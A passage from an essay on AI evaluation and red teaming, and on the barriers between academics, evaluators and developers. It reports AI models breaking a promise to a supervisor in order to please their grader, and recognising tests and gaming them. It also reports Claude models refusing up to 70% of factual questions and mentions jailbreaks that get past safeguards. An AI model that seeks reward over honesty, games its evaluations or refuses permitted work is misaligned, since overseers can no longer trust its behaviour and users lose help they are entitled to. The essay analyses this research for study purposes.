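A model that completed half of all tasks like this one would then have a time horizon of 3.4 hours instead of two, without being any more capable. In the original study, METR paid people extra for speed or success and counted any attempt unfinished after eight hours as a failure. Both rules probably made the hardest tasks look shorter than they were.

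METR published its method and its results for each task, which made Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis at Berkeley possible. But no reanalysis could make up for the shortage of long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few left that could help find its upper limit.

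METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, an academic who worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

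The new tasks are closer to real research but harder for other teams to reproduce. Another team can run an automatic scorer and get the same answer. If a score depends on what METR's staff find useful, the other team needs those staff or has to show that its own judges would agree with them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies relaxed some outer safeguards so testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic used Petri in the collaboration, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

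Whoever writes a test decides what it counts, and that choice can change which model looks better. On some of OpenAI's questions about facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less and got more answers wrong. The Claude models look better if a test counts only wrong answers, but their refusals hurt them if it counts correct ones. The better measure may depend on the use, since a doctor looking up a drug dose might be more willing to accept a refusal than someone drafting a pub quiz.

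No university took part. All six models were already on the market, so academics could have tested them too, but only with the usual safeguards in place. The companies also chose tests they had built for their own use, and an outsider might have picked different ones.

### Joint papers

Researchers can't answer some questions with only a finished model. To learn how an unwanted behavior develops during training, for example, they need versions of the model saved along the way, which developers rarely share outside the company. Evaluators have begun to write papers on such questions with developers' staff.

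Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), all at Apollo Research or OpenAI, asked in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* whether training teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work. A model that aims to help the user and one that aims for a good score will behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness, so the team had to make the two motives conflict to tell them apart.

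Two copies of the same model were each trained on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

With a version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed would earn a good score. These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that customers used.

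A university could repeat the part of this work that used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The team found that training this model to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 percentage points. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the o3 experiments without the company's help, because it hasn't released the saved versions of o3.

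Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, released on December 3, 2026, has four authors at Apollo, including lead author Teun van der Weij, and others at Redwood Research and two rival developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The paper is too new for anyone to have reused its method, and again no university was involved. But academics can use a mathematical framework more easily than a saved version of o3, since they can check the derivation and test its predictions on small models of their own.

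### Does the test measure the right thing?

Evaluators can share a test widely, run it carefully and still measure the wrong thing, which is a failure of construct validity.

A researcher could test whether a model puts its grader first by telling it that the user wants one style of code and the grader wants another, then seeing which it writes. This obvious test has poor construct validity. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised it as a test, including one that reasoned it should side with the user because graders would reward that choice. The model would have appeared to serve its user when it was trying to please the grader. The team picked its examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens, but they were still a good reason to train the beliefs about what the user and grader want into the model instead of stating them in the prompt.

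METR's benchmark is a more disputed case. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The tasks are all scored automatically and involve no cooperation with anyone else. Few penalize mistakes or require the model to use limited resources well. METR itself had listed these differences from real work. Witkin also complains that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people to time the tasks.

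More recently, the writer Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that AI completes much shorter tasks in everyday work than METR's chart would suggest. He says that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from the chart implied. These figures are also imperfect, because employees choose which tasks to give the AI and may not trust it with long ones.

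The time horizon fails as a measure of how long an AI can work unsupervised in an ordinary job. But Witkin goes too far when he doubts that it measures anything of substance. It can be used to compare models' skill at self-contained technical tasks, and METR has mainly used it to check whether a new model is far ahead of the trend. It can be good enough for that purpose and still mislead someone planning a career.

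### What should a red-team report contain?

Red teaming is harder to judge than a benchmark because each exercise is different. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, compared six early exercises. Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind each ran one, Anthropic ran two, and the sixth took place at the hacker conference DEF CON. The study found no agreed definition of red teaming and no standard way to report it.

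In some of the exercises, testers looked for specific dangers, such as risks to national security. In others, organisers asked them to find anything "harmful", but some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of what had gone wrong. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they spent on experts.

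Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might be using red teaming effectively in private, but thought that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater". They also listed questions for organisers. Which version of the model will people test, and with which safeguards? Do the testers have the resources of a real attacker? Who will see the report, and could someone else repeat the exercise?

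At DEF CON in August 2024, the organisers of a public contest tried to make testing more rigorous. According to CSET (2024), everyone used Inspect to test the same model. Participants had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to cause a failure, not just that it had done so once. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model should behave. That gave everyone the same standard, but a harm that the card's writers had overlooked might not have counted. People still had to read every submission, and the judges worked all weekend.

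That December, CSET held a workshop for people from universities, government and companies. CSET (2025) reports that they agreed red teaming had no best practices. CSET suggested testing a model both with and without its safeguards. This is a good idea, because a refusal means little if the model couldn't have given a dangerous answer anyway. CSET also warned that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

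CSET researchers Ji and Shea-Blymyer later interviewed 17 red-teamers about their reports. Their paper, *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, describes agreement on four things a report should cover: the threat model, the details of the method, the harms that testers produced, and information that would help someone fix the problem. For example, a report might say that the attackers had free accounts and no programming skills, that ten people had two days each, that three of their 40 attempts produced working instructions for credit-card fraud, and that a particular filter would have stopped all three.

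A developer would want the last detail most, while an academic comparing several models would care more about the number of failed attempts. The four headings cover both, so red-teamers and academics could agree on a common format even if they kept studying different problems. CSET is part of a university, and its format is one of the more practical contributions a university has made to evaluators' work, though nobody has to use it.

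### Who is writing the rules?

Several bodies have tried to set expectations for outside evaluators. One is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It has published guidance on third-party assessment, but its members decide for themselves when to bring in outside evaluators and what to ask of them.

The European Union went further in July 2025 with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted. Signatories that develop the most powerful models agree to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as their own staff, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches properly and can't find anyone suitable. Evaluators can qualify through academic or professional expertise, so a university group is eligible if its security is good enough to handle an unreleased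 model. A computer science department may find the security requirement harder to meet than the expertise requirement.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mostly issues voluntary guidance. In a 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs, to develop procedures for red teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSET's workshop report still recommended that NIST publish a list of best practices, or at least keep bringing people together to agree on them.

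The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). Its authors come from AVERI, METR, Apollo Research, seven universities and other organisations, but not from any frontier developer. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Rules or guidance | Who wrote it | What it asks for | Whether it binds anyone |
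|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | An industry group | Good practice in third-party assessment | No |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Only companies that sign, though the AI Act behind it is law |
| NIST guidance | A US government agency | Good practice in managing and measuring AI risk | No |
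| AI Assurance Levels | Brundage and colleagues | Deeper access and more independent checking at each level | No |

At the lower assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

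Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and describe it as the best of current practice. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would mean more access to private information and less reliance on the companies' word. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. The paper appeared in January 2026, before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices. That arrangement seems closer to level 2 than level 1.

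A scale like this would be useful because an audit based on a company's unchecked logs and one based on independently checked logs can both conclude "we found no serious problems", and most readers would not know how different they were. The weakness is that several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already do this kind of assessment and would get more work if auditing became normal. Brundage and colleagues suggest some protections against bad auditors, including accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

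The proposal could also help academics, though less directly. Few university departments could audit a whole company, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack certain expertise could subcontract work or form consortia. A chemist or a statistician could then contribute without running the audit.

### Peer review, system cards and commissioned reviews

Academics usually rely on peer review to decide whether work is good enough. A journal or conference sends the paper to other researchers for review. These reviewers are normally anonymous and unpaid, and the authors don't choose them, so they are fairly independent, although in a small field they may well know the authors. The process often takes months, and by then the model tested in the paper may have a successor.

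Reviewers also see little beyond what the authors submit. A reviewer of Højmark and colleagues' paper could question the statistics, ask for another experiment or try the method on gpt-oss-120b. But they couldn't inspect the saved versions of o3, so they would have to trust the authors about the most important results. Peer review was designed mainly to catch weak reasoning, and it works much less well when only the authors can examine the evidence.

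A system card's writers, by contrast, can see almost everything and usually finish in time for the release, but they work for the company, and no outsider has to approve what they publish.

Commissioned reviews, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, fall between the two. The reviewer works for another organisation and may read internal documents or question staff, and the work can take weeks instead of months. But the company still chooses the reviewer and negotiates the terms. Most academics would consider it a serious conflict of interest if journal authors could pick their own referees in a similar way.

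Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not change its conclusions. Auditors would also choose their own measures, whereas reviewers of a system card can usually comment only on the measures the company chose.

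They also want an audit's conclusions to expire once the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance because the company has changed the model. Journals have no equivalent, so a paper about a model that nobody uses any more stays in the literature, and people can keep citing it as evidence about AI in general.

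## Why do the groups stay apart?

Limited access explains part of the separation, as people often say. Academics can't see unreleased models or internal records, so they study something else. But evaluators who are already inside a company also hold back much of what they know, and some academics might turn down an invitation. If Anthropic offered a university laboratory the same desks, computers and permissions that it has given METR, that would remove some obstacles at once but hardly change others.

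### Secrecy and security

Hurel and colleagues tried to identify what could go wrong when a company gives outsiders access. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including people from evaluation organisations and frontier developers. Google supported the project, so the paper may be biased towards developers' worries, although it does not represent the company's views.

The team produced a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. They count six kinds of access and seven risks in their summary, but the printed matrix has eight rows and an extra column for "weaponisation", the harm that could follow from the other risks. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it helps only indirectly.

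This row covers queries, where the evaluator sends prompts and sees the answers, and sometimes the raw chain of thought or the probabilities for each word.

| Risk | Rating | How query access could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Someone trains a copy on the model's answers |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Probing reveals what the model can do |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Queries leave the model unchanged |
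| Jailbreak | High | Someone finds prompts that get past the safeguards |
| Accidental exposure | Low | An evaluator reveals a weakness by mistake |
| Credential compromise | Medium | An evaluator's login leaks |
| Access persistence | Medium | The account still works after the evaluation ends |
| Weaponisation | Medium | A working jailbreak spreads to people who want to cause harm |

The high rating for jailbreaks is almost true by definition, because nobody can jailbreak a model without sending it prompts. Millions of customers can already send prompts to a released model, so one more evaluator adds very little risk. The rating makes more sense for an unreleased model or a version without its usual safeguards. Letting evaluators change a model's weights is much riskier, and is rated high for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and access persistence.

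The ratings don't cover how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, which a company would also want to know when deciding whether to admit an evaluator. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples involve someone other than an evaluator, such as a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets.

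The closest example is Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the model's files, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

### The developers' case for limits

The LLaMA leak is a strong argument for caution, because a company can't recall weights once strangers have copied them, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Companies have also spent enormous sums on methods that an observant visitor could memorise, and foreign governments are among those who want them. Every outside organisation with access adds accounts that someone could steal, and a small non-profit or a university department is probably an easier target than a frontier developer.

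Testing itself can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in happened during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. If OpenAI couldn't contain its own models, it has a good reason not to send them to a laboratory where a doctoral student set up the isolated machine. A company's staff also know its systems better than outsiders. The company could reasonably conclude that a few carefully chosen evaluators will find most of what its staff missed, at much less risk than a hundred university groups would pose.

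It would be hard to dismiss any of this, but it supports careful access better than it supports refusal.

Hurel and colleagues list ways to reduce the risks, such as secure environments where evaluators can use the weights without copying them, logs of each session, and logins that expire automatically. METR's team at Anthropic works on company computers, which avoids Meta's mistake.

METR has also shown that a small organisation can take secrecy seriously. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the people evaluating a model can see what it writes. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them not to confirm that it lacks access to something, since a listener could work out the rest by elimination.

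A university laboratory would find these rules hard to work under. A doctoral student couldn't present the work at a seminar, or perhaps even tell the student at the next desk which company's model it involved. In the thought experiment, access would bring the laboratory closer to the evaluators but separate it further from other academics. METR's staff already face a version of this problem. They may not use non-public information to comment on AI developers, so they sometimes have to keep quiet when outsiders get something wrong.

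### Legal risk

Researchers who test a chatbot without the company's invitation risk losing their accounts, which they may need for all their other work. Companies' terms of service usually forbid what safety researchers most want to try, such as jailbreaking a model or getting it to produce hate speech.

Two American laws add to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who use its computers without authorisation or go beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Lawyers can argue about whether a clever prompt breaks either law, and few academics want a court to settle the question in a case against them.

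*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest work. One artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. The company repeatedly suspended the artist without warning, and the lost subscriptions soon added up to hundreds of dollars. Other researchers chose milder attacks than they would have liked, or shared their findings only with close contacts.

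Most of this evidence comes from informal conversations among the 23 authors and their colleagues. They point out that the sample leaves out anyone the rules deterred from doing the research at all. The evidence shows that the fear is real, but not how many studies it has prevented.

They proposed that companies make two promises, which they called safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith, and would waive any terms of service that hindered this testing. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer independent review of applications and a proper appeals process. In return, researchers would protect users' privacy, avoid causing harm, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, whereas Meta and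 Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

Companies have trouble telling researchers from criminals, because their prompts can look exactly the same. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities and non-profits vet researchers. Each institution would have its own key to the model and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as a go-between for research on Meta's social media data. The proposal is sensible, and one of the few that would give academics access without personal contacts at a company. However, no company can promise immunity from prosecution, so the government would also have to act.

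### The copyright exemption

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for one to cover research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, including biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs. Opponents said the wording was so broad that it could cover Blu-ray players.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these requests, supported an exemption. It thought most of the proposed research fell outside the law but that certain prompts might violate it. It also believed the academics who said the law had a "chilling effect" on their work.

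The head of the Copyright Office recommended refusing the proposed exemption, and the Librarian of Congress agreed, according to the Federal Register (2024). The office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an official stressed the office was not judging the merits of the research.

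Both agencies may have been right, since researchers can fear a law that doesn't apply to them. But the refusal suggests that the promise to protect accounts matters more than the promise not to sue, because a company can ban someone without going to court. The next round of exemptions is under way, with the first comments due on December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Its results will apply from October 2027.

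### Who has adopted a safe harbour?

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. Other companies' protections mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as ways to get into another user's account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

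HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no company that had adopted it, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the reporter's questions.

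In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find, but asks them to coordinate the timing. This is fair if it gives the company time to protect its customers, but less fair if the company never fixes the vulnerabilities.

An invitation from Anthropic would remove most of the legal risk for the laboratory in the thought experiment, because a contract would authorise its work. Everyone else would face the same legal risk as before. A safe harbour would help far more academics, and companies could offer one without giving anybody deeper access.

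### Time and money

Evaluators who are allowed to test a model often have very little time to do it. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting days before a release, down from weeks in the past. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators had made public. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's report.

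| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

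Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Only GPT-5's testing period came close. The table doesn't clearly support the complaint that testing periods are shrinking, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024. But many developers and evaluators never publish the dates, so the testers who spoke to Axios may have seen a decline that the table doesn't show.

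Short testing periods affect the results. Apollo Research received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the model's release. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long, and gave no formal assessment.

Companies could start testing earlier, but evaluators would then have an unfinished model that might differ from the one on sale. Companies could also delay the release, but that is expensive when a rival may launch first. Neither problem justifies limiting testing to three working days.

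Evaluators also told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model, with a limit on how much they can use it. Suppose a test needs 1,000 attempts of 2 million tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), and the limit is 200,000 tokens a minute. These numbers are made up, but they show the problem:

1,000 × 2,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 10,000 minutes, or about 7 days

If four organisations split the limit equally, each needs about 28 days. A company with spare computing power could fix this in an afternoon by raising the limit.

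The cost of difficult tests would be harder to fix. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, an evaluation company that has been asked to build a benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but worrying.

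The laboratory in the thought experiment would gain time because it could begin during training, but it would still need money for the tests. Unlike evaluators, academics who study released models have plenty of time, but they often have too little money for the tests or the computing.

### Dependence on the developers

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testing periods are short and connections are limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side". The investigators of the Hugging Face incident admitted to a similar worry about future invitations.

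Developers also choose whom to invite. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped researchers get into its programmes, while some outsiders never heard back. They thought this was partly because OpenAI had too few staff to read the applications. OpenAI also decides which members of its network of outside red-teamers to call on. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

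Developers have good reasons to be selective about outside evaluators, since they need people with the right skills and adequate security. They also benefit from outside scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". A company that wants such credit has a reason to invite several evaluators, but not necessarily the harshest ones.

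Companies can withdraw what they give voluntarily. The same index found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

More access wouldn't end evaluators' dependence on companies and could deepen it, because an evaluator who works inside the company has more to lose than one who only logs in remotely. Rules can help. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's code asks signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access, for example to a model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. But Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed what counts as sufficient access, and the companies still choose the evaluators.

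### What universities and companies reward

Academics advance by publishing findings that reviewers consider new and other researchers can use. Suppose an academic laboratory spends six weeks establishing that one unreleased version of Claude can't help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic would find this extremely useful, but a journal's reviewers might ask what it teaches us about other models, and the laboratory might not have permission to answer.

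Companies can benefit from safety research without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues note that a reputation for safety helps attract customers and talented staff, and that a serious accident could damage that reputation. They deliberately left the personal values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, although all three companies they studied were founded partly to reduce the risks of AI. They thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew.

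Peer review is also slow compared with the companies' release schedules. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5. Academics can reach readers sooner by posting a preprint, a version that reviewers haven't yet approved. Longpre and colleagues posted their safe-harbour proposal in March 2024 and presented it at a conference that July. But academics whose careers depend on peer review still have to wait for it.

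This explanation is convincing, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The counts of papers showed that universities publish less than companies on models before release. This might be because journals don't reward such work or because universities can't get the models, and the counts can't distinguish between these reasons. Greater access would remove only the second.

### Careers and funding

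Companies could also be drawing safety researchers away from universities with higher pay, more computing power and better access. If so, universities would lose the people best able to work with evaluators, although those who left might keep in touch with former colleagues. Good figures on these moves, and on who pays for academic safety research, are hard to find. Some people have jobs at both companies and universities, like those who proposed the red-teaming workshop in 2024, but a few cases can't show which way most researchers are moving.

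How companies help train outsiders is better documented. Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists Anthropic's fellowship programme and the many mentors Anthropic supplies to MATS, a training programme for independent safety researchers. It also notes that Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, more than a year before METR's team arrived. Neither the fellowship nor MATS is a university programme. These schemes bring outsiders and companies together, but they may also steer newcomers towards questions company staff find interesting.

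Better access might persuade some academics to stay in academia if they would otherwise leave to get it, but it wouldn't do much to keep those who would leave for the salary.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

The evidence is best for the short testing periods, because developers and evaluators have published dates for particular models, and Apollo's missing assessment shows a direct consequence. There is much less evidence on costs, and it comes mainly from evaluators' own accounts.

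The next reason is that evaluators depend on AI companies. Companies choose most of their evaluators and can turn them away, as Anthropic did with AISI. It is less certain whether this makes evaluators' findings more favorable to the companies, since the evidence is mostly what a few evaluators have said about the pressure.

Legal risk should not rank much lower. The terms of service are public, and several researchers have lost accounts, but most of the people who described the deterrent had carried on anyway. Security ranks fourth. Theft and copying are real dangers, but LLaMA is the only leak among Hurel and colleagues' examples that closely resembles a failure of outside evaluation, and their ratings rest largely on expert judgement.

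Academic rewards rank fifth and careers last because data on them is lacking. Either could still be important. Academic rewards in particular may matter more than their rank suggests, because they are the obstacle the laboratory in the thought experiment would still face after Anthropic had given it everything else.

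## What does the separation do to the evidence about AI risk?

When the people who hold the evidence about an AI model work apart from the people best placed to criticise it, companies may make claims that nobody checks. Unfavourable findings may also be less likely to reach readers than favourable ones, and two teams may unknowingly do the same work. Academics may publish results about public models that don't hold for the systems companies use. But separation can keep critics independent and keep dangerous or private information from people who shouldn't have it, and evaluators outside academia can publish quickly.

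No study has compared similar models tested with and without academic involvement, so nobody knows how large any of these effects is. The best evidence comes from a few cases, mainly METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR isn't a university, but it usually says when a criticism relies on private material, so readers can work out which criticisms an academic could have made from the public text.

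### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic used AI research, the field it understands best, as an early indicator for other fields. If the model couldn't yet replace Anthropic's own researchers, the company saw little reason to worry about automated weapons research.

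Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

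METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The lowest answer available in the employee survey was "less than 50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Even 16 such answers couldn't show that the chance was very low.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a higher level of danger in or out. It put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one of the five employees as a no, although that person had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up.

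METR also raised two objections unrelated to the survey. The first was that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. The second was that Anthropic hadn't explained why automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields. METR thought it probably would, but wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence.

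METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the risk report. It accepted the conclusion largely because of its own tests and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. These are good reasons, but the months of public use came after Anthropic wrote the report, so the company seems to have reached the right conclusion before it had enough evidence.

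### What could an academic have found?

The table lists METR's nine criticisms, including two that METR dropped from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to fix the problems. METR called a problem "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

| Criticism | METR's rating | Possible from the public text? |
|---|---|---|
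| AI research may not give early warning for other fields | Significant | Yes |
| AI could speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Yes |
| Employees may misjudge what AI can do | Significant | Yes |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Yes |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Yes |
| The lowest possible answer was "less than 50%" | Significant | No |
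| The survey's title and wording were leading | Minor | No |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant | No |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements | Minor | No |

An academic could have made five of the nine criticisms, including three of the five significant ones, without any special access. Three of the other four required only the survey questions. Those questions would not help someone build a weapon and would give a rival company very little help, so Anthropic could have published them with almost no downside. Only the remaining criticism, about the missing answer, would still have required inside information.

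One of METR's public criticisms of Anthropic's employee survey is weaker than it looks. METR doubted the employees' judgement partly because programmers in its earlier trial had overestimated how much AI was helping them. If Anthropic's employees had made a similar mistake, they would have thought Opus 4.6 was more capable than it was, and the survey would have exaggerated the risk. METR's better point was that people are especially bad at guessing the limits of a model they have hardly used.

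Private information also made METR less worried about some things. METR saw summaries of Anthropic's exchanges with the five employees and found no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone, although, judging from the public text, its messages look like an attempt to change their minds. Anthropic also shared examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 had made and details of how employees used it, which METR took as further evidence of low risk. So secrecy can hide reassuring as well as embarrassing evidence, and an academic who sees neither may be too suspicious.

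### How Anthropic responded

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements in March and a draft review in April. It expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and restore the word "modest". In May, METR published a review of the original text and another that took these changes into account, and recommended that people read the first. METR had also published two versions of its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

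This was an improvement on METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025. An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor and six significant problems, while the published version listed nine and three, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had dealt with many of the problems in the meantime. But readers of the final version couldn't tell how much worse the first draft of the risk report had been, which would have helped them judge how carefully the company checks its own work.

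Fixing two sentences was easy, but addressing most of METR's other criticisms required better evidence. METR recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording and adding an answer option such as "less than 1%". It also wanted measures that would give earlier warning, such as how quickly AI algorithms were becoming more efficient.

In September, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. METR had asked for this kind of measure, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to publish it. Anthropic calculated the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't check it.

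### Less than two, or about two?

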